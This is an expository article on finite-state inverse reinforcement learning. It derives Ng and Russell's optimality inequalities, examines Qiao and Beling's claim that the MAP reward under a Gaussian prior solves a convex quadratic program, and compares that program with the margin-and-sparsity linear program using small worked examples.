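# Finite-State Inverse Reinforcement Learning as a Convex Quadratic Program with a Bayesian Prior

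## Rewards, optimal behaviour and the inequalities that link them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In IRL, an observer starts with a record of behaviour, usually from someone competent called "the expert", and looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour the best available. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000.

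In inverse reinforcement learning, many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, including the one that assigns zero to everything, so every method needs some rule for choosing among them. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, start from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) belief about the rewards and pick the most probable reward function that fits what the expert did. They argued that, with finitely many states, finding this function is a convex quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. Their argument rests on linear inequalities due to Ng and Russell, and understanding these requires a little of the theory of sequential decisions.

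### Markov decision processes

A finite Markov decision process (MDP) has n states and m actions. At each step the agent is in some state s, receives a reward r(s), picks an action a and moves to a random next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. For each action a, these probabilities form an n × n matrix P_a. Row s gives the probability of moving from s to each state after taking a, so every row sums to one. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

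The reward depends only on the state, so the reward function is a vector r of n numbers. Many papers also let the reward depend on the action. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the usual reasons for the simpler choice, which are that behaviour typically carries little information about the value of individual actions and that a richer reward makes overfitting more likely.

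A policy π is a rule that names an action π(s) for each state. Its value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π for ever. That total is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of wherever the agent lands next. Writing P_π for the matrix whose row s comes from the action π(s), and stacking the n values into a vector, this is

V = r + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r,

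where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists. Averaging a vector with the probabilities in P_π cannot enlarge its biggest entry, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it, so no vector except zero can equal γP_π times itself. The entries of (I − γP_π)⁻¹ also have a plain meaning: the one in row s and column s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s, with later visits discounted. The value of a policy is just visits times rewards.

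One more quantity is needed. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once, in state s, and following π from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ P_a(s, s′)V(s′), summing over the next state s′.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state. Finite MDPs with discounting always have such a policy, and one that picks a single fixed action in each state will do; *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents this as the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". More useful for the inverse problem is the test for optimality: π is optimal exactly when, in every state, π(s) has the highest Q of all the actions. Half of this is obvious, since if some other action had a higher Q in some state, switching to it there would improve the policy. The other half is more surprising, because it means that checking one-step deviations is enough and nobody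 needs to compare π with the mⁿ policies that exist. If no single switch pays, then V satisfies Bellman's equation,

V(s) = r(s) + γ max over a of Σ P_a(s, s′)V(s′).

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this equation has only one solution, because its right-hand side pulls any two candidate solutions closer together. The solution is the best achievable value, so a policy is optimal exactly when its value function solves the equation. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states the same equivalence.

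### The inverse problem

In IRL the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and has observations of the expert instead of the reward. The task is to find a reward r under which an optimal policy could have produced those observations. Qiao and Beling's quadratic program requires the simplest case, in which the observer sees the expert's choice in every state and the expert makes no mistakes.

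Even when the expert's full policy is known, the reward is useful, mainly because it can transfer to new dynamics. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) points out that a copied policy is tied to the dynamics in which the expert acted. With the reward, one can in principle compute new behaviour when the dynamics change.

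### Deriving the inequalities

Apply the test for optimality to the observed policy. It is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every action a, the action value of π(s) is at least that of a:

r(s) + γ Σ P_π(s, s′)V(s′) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ P_a(s, s′)V(s′).

The immediate reward r(s) appears on both sides, because the agent collects it whatever it does next, and so it cancels; Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, displays the cancellation as the central step of the proof. Dividing by γ leaves a comparison of where the two actions lead. (If γ were 0, only the present would count and, with state-only rewards, every policy would be optimal, so take γ to be positive.) Collecting the states into vectors gives

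P_πV ≥ P_aV for every action a,

with the inequality holding entry by entry. Now substitute V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every action a.

This is Ng and Russell's condition. Each step above is reversible, so a reward vector satisfies the inequalities if and only if the observed policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell relabel the actions so that the expert always takes "action 1", and many later authors do the same, including Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. Without relabelling, the row for state s and action a is zero when the expert takes a in s, so its inequality is 0 ≥ 0. That leaves n(m − 1) nontrivial inequalities. A 16 × 16 grid with five moves, one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, has 256 unknown rewards and 1,024 such inequalities.

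The condition is linear in r, which is its most important property. The matrix (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ contains only known quantities, so the unknown rewards enter only as a weighted sum. This works because the policy is fixed, and under a fixed policy the value of each state is a linear function of the rewards, a fact that Ramachandran and Amir also rely on. The value of the best policy is not linear in the rewards. It is the largest of mⁿ linear functions, one for each policy, and its slope changes wherever a change in r makes a different policy the best. Solving the forward problem requires finding that maximum. In the inverse problem the expert has already supplied the policy, so only comparisons with the alternatives remain. If the rewards depended on the action, the immediate terms on the two sides of the first inequality would differ, but the result would still be linear.

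The condition uses "greater than or equal". Strict inequalities for all the actions the expert does not take would make the observed policy the only optimal one, as *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes for problems with a fixed number of steps. This would rule out an expert who breaks a tie between two equally good actions. It would also remove the boundary of the set of solutions, which is awkward for optimisation because the best point may lie there.

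### The feasible reward set

The reward functions that satisfy the inequalities make up the feasible reward set. Each inequality confines r to one side of a flat surface through the origin, and the set is the region where all those sides overlap. If the expert's policy is optimal under r, it is also optimal under r multiplied by any non-negative number, and if it is optimal under two reward functions, it is optimal under their sum. The set is therefore a convex cone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also draws the set as a cone, for rewards that depend on actions, and then restricts it to non-negative rewards that sum to one, which fixes their scale.

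Whatever the expert does, the cone contains the zero reward and every other constant reward, one that gives all states the same number c. Under such a reward each state has the value c/(1 − γ). Since the rows of P_π and P_a both sum to one, P_πV and P_aV are equal and every inequality holds with equality. Constant rewards therefore make every policy optimal, so they cannot explain the expert's behaviour. Adding a constant to any feasible reward also gives another feasible reward. The reward cannot be identified even from perfect information about optimal behaviour, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit to Russell's 1998 paper. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) makes the same point when it defines the feasible set.

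Choosing the values first also shows how large the set is. Since V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r, any V determines the rewards r = (I − γP_π)V. The expert's policy is optimal for these rewards provided that, in each state, the expert's action leads to at least as high an expected value as the others. If rewards can depend on actions, this condition is unnecessary, because for any V and any non-negative penalties on the actions the expert avoids, some reward function produces exactly those values and penalties. State-only rewards therefore restrict which values are possible, although the set is still a cone.

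### An example with two states

A simple example has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "switch" moves it to the other state, both with certainty. The expert chooses "stay" in state 1 and "switch" in state 2, so its next state is always state 1 and both rows of P_π are (1, 0).

With γ = 0.9, the matrix (I − γP_π)⁻¹ has rows (10, 0) and (9, 1). An expert who starts in state 1 makes ten discounted visits to it and none to state 2; one who starts in state 2 makes a single visit there and nine discounted visits to state 1. The values are therefore

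V(1) = 10r₁ and V(2) = 9r₁ + r₂.

In state 1 the alternative is to switch, which leads to state 2, and the inequality is V(1) ≥ V(2). In state 2 the alternative is to stay, which also leads to state 2, and the inequality is again V(1) ≥ V(2). Subtracting the two values gives r₁ − r₂, so both conditions reduce to

r₁ ≥ r₂.

For a general discount factor γ, the values are r₁/(1 − γ) and r₂ + γr₁/(1 − γ). Their difference is still r₁ − r₂, which does not depend on γ.

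With r₁ on the horizontal axis and r₂ on the vertical axis, the feasible reward set is the half-plane on and below the diagonal r₁ = r₂. Points on the diagonal are the constant rewards. The pairs (1, 0), (100, 99) and (−3, −5) are all feasible. The last pair gives both states negative rewards, and the expert stays in the less unpleasant one. The expert's behaviour shows that the first state is at least as good as the second, but not how much better it is or whether either state is good.

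If the expert instead switches states at every step, optimality in state 1 requires V(2) ≥ V(1), and optimality in state 2 requires the reverse. The two values must therefore be equal, which happens only when r₁ = r₂, so no informative state-only reward explains this behaviour. Zhu and colleagues warn of a similar result in real data, where a subject who pursues one subgoal after another can look so inconsistent that solving the original problem probably returns a reward of zero everywhere.

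It takes at least three states to show why the choice within the feasible set matters in practice. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other, or stay, and the expert always goes to state 1. The inequalities then reduce to r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≥ r₃, and the rewards (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5) both satisfy them. If a later change closes off state 1, an agent that starts elsewhere will settle in state 2 if it maximises the first reward and in state 3 if it maximises the second. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. A reward is worth inferring because it may transfer to such changes, but that depends on choosing a good one from the feasible set.

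If the expert randomises in a particular way that favours better actions, observing it under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust credit this result to Cao and colleagues. Often only one environment is available, and the choice among candidate rewards must then be based on something other than the behaviour.

### Beliefs about rewards, and convex problems

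One source is prior belief. Bayesian statistics treats the unknown reward vector as random and represents the observer's beliefs about it, before seeing any behaviour, with a probability distribution called the prior. The mean of Qiao and Beling's Gaussian prior is the observer's best guess for each reward, and its covariance matrix expresses how confident the observer is in those guesses and how the rewards of different states are correlated.

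The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if a candidate r were the true reward. Qiao and Beling use a hard likelihood, which gives an observed action weight 1 if it is optimal under r and 0 otherwise. Ramachandran and Amir use a Boltzmann likelihood, in which better actions are exponentially more probable but the expert may still choose a worse one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, which describes the observer's beliefs after seeing the behaviour. With the hard likelihood and the two-state expert, this means removing the half-plane where r₂ exceeds r₁ and rescaling the prior on the rest.

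People who want a single reward vector from a posterior distribution usually take one of two summaries. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the reward vector with the highest posterior density. The posterior mean is the average of all reward vectors, weighted by their posterior probability. The two are equal for a symmetric bell curve but differ when the distribution is lopsided. For example, a density that is highest at zero and tails off to the right has its MAP estimate at zero and its mean above zero. Restricting a bell curve to the region where a set of inequalities holds tends to make it lopsided.

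Finding a MAP estimate is an optimisation problem, and its difficulty depends heavily on convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. The feasible reward set is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. When a convex function is minimised over a convex set, every local minimum is a global one, so a solver that moves downhill until it can go no further has found the best answer. Zhu and colleagues observe that most formulations of IRL lack this property, so convergence is not always guaranteed. They are particularly concerned about psychology and neuroscience, where irreproducible results do real damage because later analyses and experiments may build on the estimated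 reward.

Two kinds of convex problem recur in finite-state IRL. A linear program (LP) has a linear objective and linear constraints. A quadratic program (QP) also has linear constraints, but its objective contains squares and products of the unknowns. A QP is convex when the quadratic part of its objective never curves downward. If that part curves upward in every direction, the QP has at most one minimum, which may lie inside the allowed region or on its boundary.

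Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the main methods handle this differently. Qiao and Beling place a Gaussian prior on the reward and report the MAP estimate, which they find by solving a QP with the inequalities as constraints. Ng and Russell use a margin rule, choosing a feasible reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible, which gives an LP. Ramachandran and Amir keep the whole posterior. To show why, they use an MDP with four states, where the expert's action in state s₁ leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. A large reward at s₁ would explain why the expert keeps returning there, but a large reward at s₂ or s₃ would explain the same policy. They concluded that there was too little information to choose just one of these rewards.

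## The most probable reward as the solution of a quadratic program

Qiao and Beling write the observer's prior as a Gaussian distribution N(μ, Σ) over reward vectors, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Its density at r is proportional to

exp(−½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ)),

which is highest at μ and falls away fastest in the directions where Σ expresses the most confidence. Their Proposition 1 states that, with this prior, computing the MAP estimate is a convex QP. The prior supplies the quadratic objective, and the expert's choices supply the linear constraints.

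### Two ways to observe the expert

An observer can ask the expert which action they would take in each of a series of states, or record the states and actions as the expert acts. Qiao and Beling argue that both kinds of data provide the same evidence about the reward if they contain the same states.

Suppose the data are t pairs (s¹, a¹), …, (sᵗ, aᵗ). If the observer asked about each state separately, the probability of the data is the product over all h of

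p(sʰ) p(aʰ | sʰ, r).

If the pairs come from a trajectory, the first factor changes for every step after the first, and the product runs over

p(sʰ | sʰ⁻¹, aʰ⁻¹) p(aʰ | sʰ, r).

The two expressions differ only in whether the observer picks the states or the dynamics produce them from the previous state and action. Neither process involves r directly, so the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for every candidate reward and cancels when the posterior is normalized.

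The argument is sound if the observer already knows the transition probabilities. The proviso about the states matters, though, because a trajectory shows what the expert does only in the states the expert visits. In the two-state example, an expert who starts in state 1 stays there, so a trajectory of any length won't show what this expert would do in state 2.

The remaining part is the product of the factors p(aʰ | sʰ, r). Under the hard likelihood, this product is 1 if every observed choice is optimal and 0 otherwise. Observing the same choice again therefore has no effect, and a single mistake by the expert gives the true reward a posterior density of zero.

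### From the posterior to the program

When the data cover every state, the rewards with likelihood 1 are exactly those in the feasible reward set. The posterior is then the Gaussian prior truncated to that set and scaled up by one divided by the set's prior probability. This factor is the same for every r, so it does not affect where the maximum lies. Qiao and Beling plot a bell-shaped surface over two rewards before and after truncation, showing that its highest point moves.

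Taking the logarithm of the density and reversing its sign turns the search for the maximum into

minimise ½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ)

subject to (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every action a, and r_min ≤ r ≤ r_max.

If Σ is positive definite, meaning the prior has some variance in every direction, the objective curves upward everywhere. The constraints are also linear, so the problem is a convex QP with a single minimiser. When Σ is the identity matrix, the objective is half the squared distance from μ, and the solution is the feasible reward closest to the prior mean. Other covariance matrices change how distance is measured.

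An advantage of this formulation is that it inverts a single matrix and never solves the forward problem, whereas a method that searches through rewards and computes the best policy for each one has to solve an MDP at every step. Each state also has its own unknown reward, so there is no need to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-picked features, an assumption Qiao and Beling particularly wanted to avoid. The prior determines the scale and level of the reward, which the inequalities leave undetermined.

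The step from a truncated Gaussian to a QP is standard in statistics, where the same problem arises in fitting a Gaussian model to a function that must, for example, never decrease. *Gaussian process emulators for computer experiments with inequality constraints* (2016) finds the mode of a Gaussian vector restricted to a convex set by solving a quadratic problem with an off-the-shelf solver. *Approximating Gaussian Process Emulators with Linear Inequality Constraints and Noisy Observations* (2019) does the same and suggests using the mode both as a point estimate and as a starting point for sampling. Those applications also have measurements of the function, whereas in IRL the observer never sees a reward, and everything learned from the expert enters through inequalities.

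The optimality conditions for the QP show how each choice by the expert affects the answer. Write the nontrivial inequalities as Gr ≥ 0, with one row of G for each state and each action the expert rejected there. As long as the bounds on r play no part, the solution has the form

r̂ = μ + ΣGᵀλ,

where λ contains one non-negative number for each inequality, and that number is zero whenever the inequality holds strictly at r̂. The entries in a row of G are differences in discounted visits between taking the expert's action and taking the rejected one. A positive λ therefore raises the rewards of states to which the expert's action leads more often and lowers those to which the rejected action leads more often, while Σ spreads the change to correlated states. Choices that the prior mean already explained comfortably usually have λ = 0 and leave the estimate alone.

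### Rewards that depend on the action

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, extended the program to rewards that depend on both state and action. The unknown is now a vector R with nm entries. Let C_π be the matrix that picks out of R the reward for the expert's action in each state, and let C_a be the one that picks out the reward for action a. The values under the expert's policy are V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹C_πR, and the test for optimality is

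C_πR + γP_πV ≥ C_aR + γP_aV for every action a.

The immediate rewards no longer cancel, but substituting for V still leaves a linear condition:

[C_π − C_a + γ(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹C_π]R ≥ 0.

With a Gaussian prior on R, the MAP estimate again solves a convex QP. If all actions in a state earn the same reward, the first two terms cancel, leaving Ng and Russell's condition. There are still n(m − 1) nontrivial inequalities but m times as many unknowns, so more of the estimate depends on the prior.

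Lin and colleagues also allow the expert to randomise, in which case C_π and P_π contain averages over the expert's actions. The value of a state is then the average of the Q values of the actions in the mixture. For the expert to be optimal, this average must be at least as large as each of those Q values, which is possible only if they are all equal. Every pair of actions that the expert mixes therefore adds an equation to the constraints, which confines the feasible set to a lower-dimensional subspace. The QP remains convex, but a Gaussian prior gives such a set a probability of zero.

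Lin and colleagues tested the single-agent program on a simulated soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid. Each of the game's 800 states recorded the two players' positions and who had the ball. In the version with state-only rewards, the prior mean was 0.8 when player A had the ball and −0.8 when player B had it. The program recovered rewards for A that were much further from the truth than those from a method that modelled both players. The same happened after they added a "shoot" action whose reward depended on the choice to shoot. Convexity did not help, because the single-agent model treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. They suspect that the model therefore misses how each player's policy responds to the other's.

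### Finitely many states, a complete policy and known dynamics

Proposition 1 assumes "a countable state and control space and a stationary policy." This is too broad, because a countable state space can be infinite. The proof uses an n × n covariance matrix and a density whose constant contains that matrix's determinant, and both require a finite n. With infinitely many independent rewards, each of variance 1, the objective's sum of squared deviations from the mean would be infinite with probability one for a reward function drawn from the prior, and "most probable" would need another definition. Infinitely many actions cause less trouble because they only add linear constraints. The problem stays convex, but it is no longer a QP that an ordinary solver accepts.

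This looks like a slip of wording, and the proposition should read "finite". Qiao and Beling define a finite MDP at the start and, just before the proposition, assume that a computer can store all the states, values and transition probabilities.

The requirement for a complete policy is more restrictive. The matrix P_π has a row for every state, and the inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ combines all of them, so one unknown row can affect the inequalities for states where the expert's choice is known. Qiao and Beling acknowledge that their derivation assumes an optimal action at every state. For states with no observation, they mention averaging the transition probabilities over all possible actions as a naive way to fill the gaps. The first two methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which the QP builds on, also assume that the entire policy is known.

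The observer must also know the transition probabilities. If they are estimates, the QP is still convex, but its feasible set may exclude the true reward. If the observer treats them as unknowns, the constraints are no longer linear because they contain products of transition probabilities and rewards. In *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of optimisation models, Dong (2026) explicitly assumes a known finite MDP and a demonstrated deterministic policy when formulating IRL as a convex QP.

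The covariance matrix Σ must also be invertible. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) gave some pairs of rewards a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, which made Σ singular. They added a small multiple of the identity matrix (0.0001 in their experiments) to Σ and used the inverse of the result. Those rewards are then almost perfectly correlated in the prior, and the minimiser remains unique.

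### Solving the two-state example

In the two-state example, the expert stays in state 1 and switches in state 2, and the feasible rewards are those with r₁ ≥ r₂. Take Σ = I and ignore the bounds. The program is then

minimise ½[(r₁ − μ₁)² + (r₂ − μ₂)²] subject to r₁ ≥ r₂.

Suppose first that the observer expects state 1 to be the better one and sets μ = (1, 0). This mean already satisfies the inequality, so the program, which minimizes the distance to μ, returns (1, 0). The MAP estimate is the same as before the observer saw any behaviour, but the posterior differs from the prior. Under the prior, r₁ − r₂ has mean 1 and variance 2, so the behaviour rules out the 24% of the prior probability that lies above the diagonal.

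Now suppose that the observer expects a preference for state 2 and sets μ = (0, 1). The inequality fails at this mean, so the solution is the closest point on the diagonal. The formula for the solution gives r̂ = (0, 1) + λ(1, −1), and the two entries are equal when λ = ½, so r̂ = (0.5, 0.5). Under this reward both states are worth the same and all four deterministic policies are optimal, even though the expert clearly prefers state 1.

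With μ = (0, 0), the observer initially expects neither state to be better. The zero vector satisfies r₁ ≥ r₂ with equality, so the program returns it, and every policy is again optimal. The observer now believes that state 1 is almost certainly better than state 2, because the constraint removes the half of the prior where r₂ > r₁, but the single reported reward vector does not reflect this belief.

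### Why the solution is the prior mean or a boundary point

These outcomes occur because the program returns μ whenever μ is feasible, since the objective is zero at r = μ and positive everywhere else. The zero reward is feasible for every policy in every MDP, so **a prior with mean zero gives the zero reward**, whatever the expert does and whatever Σ is. Every constant reward is also feasible, so an observer who guesses the same number for all states, as someone with no knowledge of the task might, gets that number back.

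*Finite-dimensional approximation of Gaussian processes with inequality constraints* (2017) notes a corresponding condition in the statistics of constrained curves, where the ordinary mean satisfies the constraints exactly when its coefficient vector lies inside the permitted convex set. In that setting, measurements have usually moved the mean towards the true curve before the constraints are imposed, whereas in IRL the mean comes entirely from the observer.

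If μ is not feasible, the solution lies on the boundary of the feasible set, again assuming that the bounds on r do not affect the solution. If every nontrivial inequality held strictly at the solution, moving a short distance towards μ would lower the objective without violating any of them, which contradicts optimality. At least one inequality must therefore hold with equality, so in some state another action is exactly as good as the one the expert chose.

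A reward with such a tie can still contain some information. In the three-state example, where the constraints are r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≥ r₃, the program with Σ = I and μ = (0, 1, −1) returns (0.5, 0.5, −1). This reward correctly makes state 3 worse than state 1, but it makes states 1 and 2 equal even though the expert always chose state 1. An optimal policy for this reward may therefore choose state 2 forever.

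The QP therefore returns a reward under which the expert's policy is uniquely optimal only if the prior mean was already such a reward. Otherwise, at least one other policy is also optimal. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants the estimated reward to reproduce the expert's behaviour, because the outcome depends on how the forward algorithm breaks ties. Even rounding error can change the result. If the solver stops at (0.5000001, 0.4999999), the forward algorithm recovers the expert's policy, but swapping those two numbers gives the reverse.

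The rule makes one of Qiao and Beling's results harder to interpret. They tested the QP on grid worlds with five actions, where a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.65 and in another direction with probability 0.2, and failed with probability 0.15. They report that, given the complete policy, the QP found a reward with an optimal policy identical to the one observed. They do not state the prior mean, which may already have favoured the expert's policy. Alternatively, the solver may have stayed slightly inside the constraints, or the forward algorithm may have broken ties in favour of that policy. The result is consistent with the theory, but it does not show that the QP learned the reward from the behaviour.

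### Strict inequalities and tied actions

Qiao and Beling's original program differs slightly from the one given above. They state Ng and Russell's condition with "greater than or equal", but their QP constraints use "greater than", both for the inequalities and for the bounds on r. Read literally, for every action a, these constraints have no solution, because the row for the expert's own action becomes 0 > 0.

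Even with those rows deleted, the strict program may have no solution. The remaining set does not include its boundary, and for a mean outside the set, the minimum would lie on that boundary. In the two-state example with μ = (0, 1), the rewards (0.5 + ε, 0.5 − ε) satisfy r₁ > r₂ for every positive ε and have an objective of (0.5 + ε)². This approaches 0.25 as ε shrinks, but no permitted reward attains 0.25, so the program has no solution. A zero mean fails in the same way, since permitted rewards come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. The strict program has a minimum only if the mean itself satisfies all the strict constraints.

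Later work generally uses closed constraints. Lin and colleagues write "greater than or equal" in both of their 2014 papers, and Zhu and colleagues use it for both the optimality conditions and the bounds. This change guarantees that a solution exists but allows the ties described above.

It also raises a question about the likelihood. A likelihood should be a probability distribution over what the expert might do, but the hard likelihood gives weight 1 to every optimal action, so the weights of two tied actions add up to 2. In their paper on zero-sum games, where the inference concerns the pair of policies that the two players follow, Lin and colleagues begin with a more careful model. If K(r) pairs are consistent with equilibrium under the reward r, each has probability 1/K(r). They then assume that the equilibrium is unique for all rewards of interest, so K(r) = 1 and the factor disappears.

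If a single agent picks at random among the optimal deterministic policies and the factor 1/K is kept, the posterior density has no maximum when μ = (0, 1). At (0.5, 0.5) all four policies are optimal, so K = 4 and the density is a quarter of what the hard likelihood gives. Just below the diagonal only the expert's policy is optimal, so K = 1 and the density jumps to nearly four times its value at (0.5, 0.5). The strict inequalities caused the same problem. Assuming a unique optimal policy does not avoid it, because that assumption excludes the boundary altogether.

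The posterior distribution is the same in all these versions because the boundary has zero probability under a Gaussian prior. Changing the likelihood there affects only whether the posterior density has a maximum. Giving each tied action weight 1 is thus a convention that makes the MAP estimate well defined, and it is acceptable if it isn't taken as a claim about how experts break ties. Two years later, Qiao and Beling used Bayesian IRL to classify agents in *Recognition of Agents Based on Observation of Their Sequential Behavior* (2013), with a Boltzmann likelihood and a Gaussian process model. Under that model, the probability of the data varies continuously with the reward, so this difficulty does not arise.

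### An expert who always switches

The closed program has another weakness when the expert switches states at every step. The feasible set is then only the diagonal r₁ = r₂, but the QP still has a unique solution. With Σ = I, the QP replaces both entries of μ with their average, so the means (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give (0.5, 0.5).

A solver reports this as an ordinary success, with the same answer as for the original expert with μ = (0, 1). But the original expert's behaviour has a good explanation, such as (1, 0), which the prior happened to discourage, while no state-only reward is a good explanation of the switching expert's behaviour, whatever the prior. Despite its faults, the strict program would have revealed this, because it has no feasible point even after the rows requiring 0 > 0 are removed.

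The Bayesian interpretation also fails. The diagonal is a line in a plane, so its prior probability is zero, and rescaling the posterior would mean dividing by zero. The QP then finds the point on the line where the prior density is highest. This is reasonable to compute, but it is not the mode of a posterior obtained from Bayes' rule.

Allowing the reward to depend on the action removes this obstacle. A reward of 1 for switching and 0 for staying makes constant switching the only optimal policy. Suppose that γ = 0.9, Σ = I, and the prior mean is 0 for both actions in state 1 and 1 for both in state 2. The extended program then assigns switching a reward of about 0.15 in state 1 and 1.17 in state 2, and it assigns staying a reward of 0 in state 1 and about 0.68 in state 2. Switching is now strictly better in state 1. In state 2 the two actions tie, as the general rule requires for an infeasible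 mean. If the prior mean were zero for every state and action, the extended program would still return a reward of zero.

### An exact version of the claim

Suppose that an MDP has finitely many states and actions, and that the observer knows its transition probabilities, its discount factor and the single action the expert takes in each state. Let the prior on the reward vector be N(μ, Σ) with Σ positive definite, and let the optimality constraints be non-strict inequalities. Then exactly one reward vector has the highest prior density among those that make the expert's policy optimal, and it is the solution of a convex QP. If the feasible set has a nonempty interior, its prior probability is positive, and this vector is the MAP estimate under a hard likelihood that gives weight 1 to every optimal action. The result still holds with closed bounds on the rewards if at least one feasible reward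 vector remains, and the MAP interpretation holds if the remaining set has a nonempty interior.

Proposition 1 is therefore correct about convexity if "countable" is changed to "finite" and the strict inequalities to closed ones. It does not imply that the estimated reward explains the expert's behaviour. The most common default, a prior mean of zero, satisfies every condition and always produces a reward that explains nothing. Dong in effect uses this default, since his objective includes half the sum of the squared reward weights, but he also sets a target margin of one unit by which each of the expert's actions should beat the alternatives, and penalises any shortfall.

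## Choosing a reward by margin and sparsity

An observer who doesn't know what the expert wants might centre a Gaussian prior on zero, and Qiao and Beling's QP would then return a reward of zero. Ng and Russell's earlier linear program needs no guess about the rewards. Its objective favours rewards that are zero in most states and that make the expert's choices clearly better than the alternatives. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell offered the preference for clearly better choices as one of several "natural heuristics". According to The Gradient, they thought other heuristics might also be useful.

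### Ng and Russell's linear program

In each state s, let the gap g_s(r) be the amount by which the expert's action beats its closest rival in expected next-state value:

g_s(r) = min over a ≠ π(s) of [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹r]_s.

The program is

maximise Σ g_s(r) − λ‖r‖₁, summing over all states s,

subject to (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every action a, and −r_max ≤ r ≤ r_max.

Here ‖r‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and the observer sets λ ≥ 0. A constant reward has a gap of zero everywhere, so its first term is zero. In each state, the first term counts only the alternative action with the smallest gap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) instead add up the differences over all the alternatives, which lets an obviously bad action raise the total. The slides also explain why r is bounded. Doubling a reward doubles every gap, so without a bound the objective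 could grow forever.

The penalty produces sparsity because it grows by λ for every unit of reward, including the first. A state therefore gets a nonzero reward only if that reward increases the gaps enough to outweigh the penalty. A squared penalty doesn't have this effect because it grows very slowly when the reward is near zero.

The three-state example shows both terms at work. The expert always goes to state 1, so the gap in every state is r₁ − max(r₂, r₃), and the objective is

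3[r₁ − max(r₂, r₃)] − λ(|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃|).

Let r_max be 1. Raising r₁ by one unit adds 3 to the margin and λ to the penalty. Lowering r₂ and r₃ by one unit each also adds 3 to the margin, but adds 2λ to the penalty. The solution is therefore (1, −1, −1) if λ is below 1.5, (1, 0, 0) if it is between 1.5 and 3, and zero if it is above 3. Under both nonzero solutions, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. Most people would guess the middle solution, which rewards only state 1, from watching this expert.

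Extra variables let us write the minimums and absolute values in linear form. We replace g_s with an unknown t_s that may not exceed any of the individual differences in state s. Maximising the sum of the t_s raises each one until it equals the smallest difference. We also replace |r_s| with an unknown u_s, where −u_s ≤ r_s ≤ u_s, and the penalty reduces u_s to |r_s|. The objective and constraints are then linear, so the problem is an LP with 3n unknowns.

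The drawback of summing over states is that a large gap in one state can make up for no gap in another. Suppose a goal at the end of a corridor gives a reward of R for each step the agent spends there, with γ = 0.9. For an agent d steps away, moving towards the goal beats standing still by 0.9ᵈ⁻¹R, which is only about 0.14R at a distance of 20, so states near the goal dominate the sum. If the gaps in some isolated part of the environment are too small to outweigh the λ penalty, the program sets every reward there to zero, and all the actions tie. The expert's policy is still optimal, but it need not be the only optimal policy.

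### The program's revival

Zhu and colleagues revisited this program in 2025 to make it reproducible. They note that the original paper did not explain how to implement a solver, which made the method inaccessible to people who do not specialise in optimisation. Their version uses the t_s substitution and passes the problem to CVXPY, a Python package that translates convex problems into the form a solver accepts. Their code is about thirty lines long. They mention that adding the constraint t_s ≥ 0 would not change the solution. It would also make the separate optimality constraints redundant, because every difference is at least t_s and so could not be negative.

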